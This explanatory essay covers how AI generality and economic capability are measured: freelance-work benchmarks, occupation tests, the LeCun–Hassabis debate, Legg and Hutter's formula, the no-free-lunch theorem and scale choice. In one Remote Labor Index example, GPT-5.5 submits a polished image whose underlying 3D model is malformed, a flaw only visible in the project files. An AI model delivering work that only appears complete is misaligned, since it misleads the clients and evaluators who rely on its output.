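In February 2026, when the best model won or tied 74% of the time on GDPval, the best score on another test of paid work was 4%. That test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. The projects took people 29 hours on average and cost a median of $200. Human evaluators compare an AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects.

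By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Best model at launch | 2.5% |

Part of the rise comes from a better harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. The harness can't explain the whole rise, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the testers extended the time limit and added software.

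The kind of work probably explains more of the gap between the two benchmarks than the length of the projects does. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects require animation, 3D models, music or architectural drawings. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the projects that took people longest, even though longer work leaves more room for mistakes.

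In one project, the client supplied a floor plan and photographs and asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was malformed. A judge has to open the project files to notice this. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human judges gave it, though it ranked the models almost correctly. AI-judged versions of GDPval may likewise be better at ranking models than at measuring how good their work is. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis was using Gemini 3 Pro as its judge.

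Even a complete freelance project is much simpler than a job. Both benchmarks give the model a clear brief and the files it needs, but employees often have to work out what to do and where to find the information. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out hints such as where to look in the files, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham therefore expect models that score highly to change jobs before eliminating them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

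Epoch AI has tested current models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. These results come from a single research organisation, but they are better evidence of whether AI can finish jobs than a win rate on self-contained tasks.

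### Whether occupation tests beat general ones

If each occupation needs distinct abilities, questions about nursing should predict a model's performance on nursing tasks better than a general benchmark does. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with EconEvals, a set of benchmarks covering all 1,016 occupations in O*NET. GDPval covers fewer than 5% of them.

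GPT-5-mini role-plays a worker and writes a question that the worker might send to a chatbot. A stronger model checks that the question is realistic and answerable. Another AI model then judges each answer against one from OpenAI's o3-mini. Fifty questions for each of 43 GDPval occupations cost less than $1,000 to produce. Wan and colleagues estimate, with low to medium confidence, that GDPval's questions cost over $500,000.

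The rank correlation between EconEvals and GDPval scores averaged 0.67 across occupations. EconEvals predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did in most comparisons, and seven of nine results were statistically significant. Occupation-specific questions therefore seem to add some information, but the study covered only ten models, so the correlation for any one occupation is imprecise.

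Other results from the same study fit a general factor better. Wan and colleagues also built tests from real chatbot conversations, grouped by work activity, such as writing code or developing teaching materials. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came first in 35 of the 37 activities with a clear winner. A single general ability would produce this pattern, but so would an AI judge biased toward one model's style. *One Capability or Many?* also found that different kinds of paid work group together. GDPval and three other economic benchmarks all loaded most heavily on the same factor, for agentic and work-like tasks.

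Human judges have also found broad progress. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text tasks based on O*NET. It found that models mostly improve gradually across many tasks at once, with few abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Either of Epoch AI's explanations for rising benchmark scores could account for this pattern.

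### Work that the tests leave out

Existing benchmarks cover the economy unevenly. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics like mathematics and coding, although related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs. GDPval corrects much of this imbalance for office work but excludes physical work.

If testers included physical work, they would have to decide whether a robot counts as able to do a task when it costs more than a person. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform physical tasks that take up 34% of US working hours, though mostly in limited settings, and that they can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) has begun to select simulated physical tasks by economic value, using wages and the time people spend on everyday activities.

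Testers also prefer tasks they can grade. GDPval leaves out work that depends on conversations, personal data, proprietary software or extensive unwritten know-how, and these exclusions probably make models look better. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require dealing with people. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily check it in a browser. Current models are good at programming, so leaving it out probably lowers their scores.

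Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that testers should concentrate on fields where the most advanced models will earn the most, such as chip design, biology and finance, rather than try to cover the whole economy. Their benchmark, on which the best model scored 12% at launch, omits government and real estate. Choosing fields for their value to AI companies may suit investors, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of generality.

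### Falling prices and actual use

If testers value work at current prices, a system can stop meeting an economic definition without losing any ability. Once AI can do a task cheaply, competition tends to lower the price, so the task makes up less of the economy's total value. In the example with three occupations, AI could do 60% of the work by wages. If the price of that work fell by 90% and nothing else changed, it would make up only 13% of the remaining value, and the system would no longer do most economically valuable work.

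Testers can avoid this by keeping the original human prices. Mazeika and colleagues do so with a measure they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the total cost of a fixed set of projects falls when the cheapest capable worker, human or AI, does each one. Suppose freelancers charged $200 for one project and $800 for another, and an AI can do only the first, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $810, so autoflation is 19%, even though the AI can do half the projects.

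Prices also leave out benefits that users don't pay for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026, US consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it.

Patwardhan and colleagues measured capability directly by testing models on sample tasks, rather than counting the work people use AI for. New technologies can take decades to spread, so usage can lag behind capability. Usage can still reveal problems that a benchmark misses, because people tend to stop using a tool that doesn't help them.

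The two approaches currently give very different results. Wan and colleagues estimated that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on 7,159 O*NET tasks, but 79% of these tasks had little or no recorded use of Claude. Privacy rules and proprietary systems explain part of the wider gap between what models can do and the time they save. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from a language model playing the role of the worker, and Claude's records leave out people who use other companies' models.

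Usage data can also show changes in the work itself. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting as AI use grew, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. A benchmark with a fixed list of tasks cannot detect such changes, because some of the work people now pay for did not exist when its designers wrote the list.

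## The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis over whether general intelligence exists

Every test of generality depends on its designers' choice of tasks, whether they pick abilities, puzzles or paid work. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects on a more basic level because he thinks there is no general intelligence to measure. He said so on a podcast in December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed.

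### The exchange

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's argument that "general intelligence" is a name for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said that people seem general to themselves, but that this is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He had made the same point in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and preferred "advanced machine intelligence".

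Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but said a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines, meaning they could carry out any computation if they had unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

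The appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it sounds, because a laptop with enough storage can also run any program, and nobody considers it intelligent for that reason. The hard part is finding the right program from experience, which no computable learner can always do. For any program that predicts the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s, a second program can run a copy of it and always output the opposite of its prediction. The resulting series is computable, but the predictor gets every digit wrong, however much of the series it has seen. Such contrived cases rarely matter in practice, so they count against Hassabis's wording more than against his view that brains are very flexible.

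LeCun's chess example has a different weakness. It shows that people are worse than machines at one task, whereas generality concerns how many kinds of task people can learn. The invention of chess is better evidence of generality, but many people developed the game over centuries, so it is weak evidence of what one brain can do.

LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but argue that even if brains were, finite memory, time and attention would limit people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

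A rough calculation supports the first part. If each problem consists of 300 yes-or-no facts and has a yes-or-no answer, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible problems. A rule with no pattern would need a separately stored answer for each one, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But this limit applies to every physical system, so it can't show that people are specialised in the way a chess program is. If "general" means able to handle all possible problems, nothing is general, and we need another word for the difference between a person and a chess program.

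The two men disagreed less about current technology. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and LeCun also doubted that language models would reach it. Later that year, The Decoder reported that Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun maintained that current AI was not intelligent.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

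"Universal intelligence" has an exact definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate:

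Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

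The weights make the infinite sum converge. They also give higher scores to agents that look for simple patterns first, which is a formal version of Occam's razor. The formula avoids the bias that LeCun complains about because it doesn't include a human average or a list of human abilities.

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an environment. The same obstacle prevents anyone from calculating Chollet's formula for learning efficiency. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that researchers would have to solve practical problems before building a test from their measure.

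### Tests based on the formula

In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness built a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Its environments are randomly generated programs in a minimal programming language. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so a plain average of an agent's rewards approximates the weighted sum. The test gave broadly higher scores to more sophisticated learning programs.

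José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a related test in 2010, designed for any kind of test-taker. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011). People and a program took the same test, in which they moved between connected cells and had to work out where rewards and penalties would appear. The program used Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. The program scored about the same as the people.

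Nobody concluded that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person. The program could not read or hold a conversation, and would have needed a new table for almost any other task. The test worlds were small enough for a table to cover, and people's knowledge of language and physical objects was of little use in them. A test can therefore follow a very general definition closely and still sample a narrow range of tasks. The formula makes this more likely because it gives the most weight to the simplest environments.

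### How the weights decide the winner

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, and the formula doesn't specify a language. Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn the following rewards:

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Weight in one language | Weight in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
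| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

In the first language, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.525. In the second, A scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.6375. The agents are the same in both, but their ranking reverses because the shortest program for the first environment goes from one bit to three, while the shortest program for the third goes from three bits to one.

By a standard theorem, changing the language changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But with a translator of only 100 bits, a weight can still change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

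Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable agent, however simple, there is a language in which its score is as close as you like to the maximum. The shortest program in that language describes an environment that rewards the agent for behaving exactly as it already does and permanently stops rewarding it if it does anything else. Conversely, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score in the language used to define it, but a score close to the minimum in some other languages.

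One reply is that these languages are rigged, and that testers should use a simple, natural one. This would exclude the worst cases, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because judging which language is simplest requires a standard of simplicity, which the language was supposed to provide. A better reply is that some comparisons don't depend on the weights. An agent that earns more reward than another in every environment will score higher in any language, just as GPT-5 beat GPT-4 under any weighting of the ten abilities in "A Definition of AGI".

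### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against generality. David Wolpert proved the theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published a version for optimisation in 1997. Under the learning version, all learning methods perform equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible problem, with all problems weighted equally.

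A small example shows why. Suppose a problem is a string of three digits, each 0 or 1. A learner sees the first two and predicts the third. There are eight possible strings. Whatever the first two digits are, exactly two strings fit them, one ending in 0 and one in 1. Every rule for predicting the third digit is therefore right for four of the eight strings:

| Strings | Repeat the second digit | Reverse the second digit | Repeat the first digit |
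|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (000, 111) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Alternating (010, 101) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The other four | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **All eight** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

If a world contained only constant and alternating strings, the third rule would always be right, while each of the first two would fail on half the strings. The third rule is the most general one for that world. The tradeoff is that it fails on the other four strings, which never occur there.

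The real world has much more structure than the set of all possible problems. Among strings of 1,000 digits, fewer than one in 1,000 can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, so nearly all of them are essentially random. Text, physical motion and financial records, however, are full of regularities, and a learner that exploits those regularities can do well on a very wide range of real tasks. The theorem does prove that such a learner has to make assumptions about the world, which Hassabis and LeCun both accept.

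Goldfeder and colleagues therefore go too far when they use the theorem to reject definitions that cover everything computable. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't count all environments equally, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. They also argue that a system with finite energy can spend almost none on each of infinitely many tasks. This assumes that work on one task does nothing for the others. In the training experiments, practice in one subject often helped in another, although it sometimes did harm. Legg and Hutter's formula also defines a scale, which can be useful even if nothing could reach the top.

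### The case for specialised, adaptable systems

The stronger part of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues concerns what developers should aim for. They classify definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether those tasks include everything, everything important, everything people can do, or only the important things people can do. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and reject all the popular definitions. For example, they don't consider people general, so they call the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent for using a well-educated adult as the standard of generality.

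Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Testers would measure how fast it acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal resembles Chollet's definition, but they reject his use of people as the benchmark.

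Their main example of the value of specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on one problem. They don't expect the best system for that problem to also be the best at folding laundry. They also point to negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another, and to models that send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters.

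The last example can support either side. A model that contains many specialists and chooses between them is still one system with a wide range of abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system could match a specialist by specialising internally. The evidence on whether specialists perform better is also mixed, since early language models often outperformed specialised programs.

The proposed measure also has the problem it was meant to solve, because testers must choose what a system should learn before they can measure how fast it learns, and two systems may rank differently on different choices. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the choice to tasks with "utility" but do not define the word. They criticise OpenAI's definition because it would require tests on an ever-growing set of tasks, but testing whether a system can learn to beat people at anything would require just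 as many. A practical advantage of the proposal is that testers can sample new tasks and time the learning without first listing every skill a system should have.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take nearly the opposite view in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and answer yes. In their view, general intelligence requires breadth and reasonable depth, but not perfection or mastery of every field, which no individual person has. They argue that if individual people count as generally intelligent, current language models do too.

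This is a good reply to anyone who sets a standard for machines that people don't meet. It also avoids LeCun's objection, because it only compares machines with people and doesn't require either to be universal. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that language alone is not enough. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. But a paralysed person could not pass that test either, and we would not doubt their intelligence.

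Learning and memory are a better basis for an objection. The leading models of early 2026 failed almost completely at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5 could not store long-term memories. People with severe amnesia are still intelligent, as Chen and his co-authors could reply, but they usually can't hold a job or live alone, so a system with the same impairment would not do most of what people expect from AGI. The objection based on unfamiliar games is now much weaker, because GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games once its harness preserved its reasoning.

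### Generality without intelligence

A third group wants to keep the word "general" and drop "intelligence". In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) identify three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that AI systems should do well at many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence (stability), and that a real underlying capacity produces the scores (realism). They argue that evaluators need only generality.

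Part of their evidence is that users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, do not always prefer the models with higher ARC-AGI scores. This is weak evidence against a general capacity, because votes also reflect style and most pairs of benchmarks correlate strongly.

Dhar and colleagues also offer a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports, and it does well at all of them. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails because their demands are incompatible. The outcome depends on how they set up the case, because the first robot had practised polo and the second had not. If the sports made incompatible demands, the first robot would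 face them too.

The mathematics also needs correcting. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. They later argue that an average is not enough and add the 2021 measure by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which depends on how a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty. Unlike the original, their version measures the spread around the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves, which changes the result.

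Under the 2021 formula, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 5 is far more general than one that solves only the tasks from 5 to 10. The new formula gives both a spread of 3.2. It also rates a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 as less general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 1.

Dhar and colleagues could fix this by returning to the 2021 formula, and their main advice would still hold. Evaluators can report how broadly and reliably a model performs without deciding whether one capacity causes the results, much as psychologists can use a statistical general factor without believing in a single mental power. But the average would still depend on the distribution of tasks. If the three environments in the earlier example were tasks, whether A or B was more general would again depend on the weights chosen.

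Evaluators also want to predict results on tasks they haven't tested, which requires some assumption about what those tasks have in common with the tested ones. Dhar and colleagues prove a theorem that assumes both come from the same distribution. If a model learns from *n* tasks instead of one, the limit on how far its future performance can fall short of its measured performance shrinks by a factor of about √*n*, so with 16 tasks the limit is about a quarter as large. Because the theorem covers only new tasks from the same distribution, a hospital can't use it to predict how a model tested on law and coding will perform in a ward.

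### A scale without a natural unit

Even if general capability exists, it may have no natural unit. A thermometer shows how much warmer one day is than another. The ranking of AI systems is usually clear enough, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the scale. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar objection to mental testing, arguing that researchers assume intelligence comes in equal units without showing that it does.

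Epoch AI's Capabilities Index illustrates the problem. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which depends on the model's capability *C* minus the benchmark's difficulty *D*. In the simplest version:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*C* − *D*))

Now replace *C* with *c* = e^*C* and *D* with *d* = e^*D*. The formula becomes score = *c* / (*c* + *d*), and it predicts exactly the same scores. For three successive models on a benchmark with *D* = 0, the two scales give:

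| Model | Score | Capability *C* | Capability *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
| Third | 88% | 2 | 7.4 |

Progress is steady on the first scale and accelerates on the second. More benchmark scores can't show which description is right, because the two formulas always predict the same scores.

METR's time horizons don't clearly avoid this problem, even though a minute is a real unit. The minutes measure how long a task takes people, and it isn't obvious that a model that can do tasks twice as long is twice as capable. If capability were proportional to the horizon, going from a 50-minute horizon to a 100-minute one would be as big an advance as all earlier progress in AI combined. On a logarithmic scale, that step would be the same size as every other doubling.

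The best reply is that many questions don't need a unit of measurement. Researchers can use rankings alone to check whether models that lead in mathematics also lead in law, and stretching the scale doesn't change rank correlations. A company choosing between two models can compare the time or money each one saves. Claims that general capability is growing exponentially, or that one model is twice as intelligent as another, do need a unit.

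Researchers may eventually find a scale for general intelligence that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices. Equal steps on a mercury thermometer didn't quite match equal steps on an alcohol one, but thermodynamics later provided a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid. AI has no comparable theory. Legg and Hutter's formula is perhaps the closest attempt, but its scale still depends on the choice of programming language.
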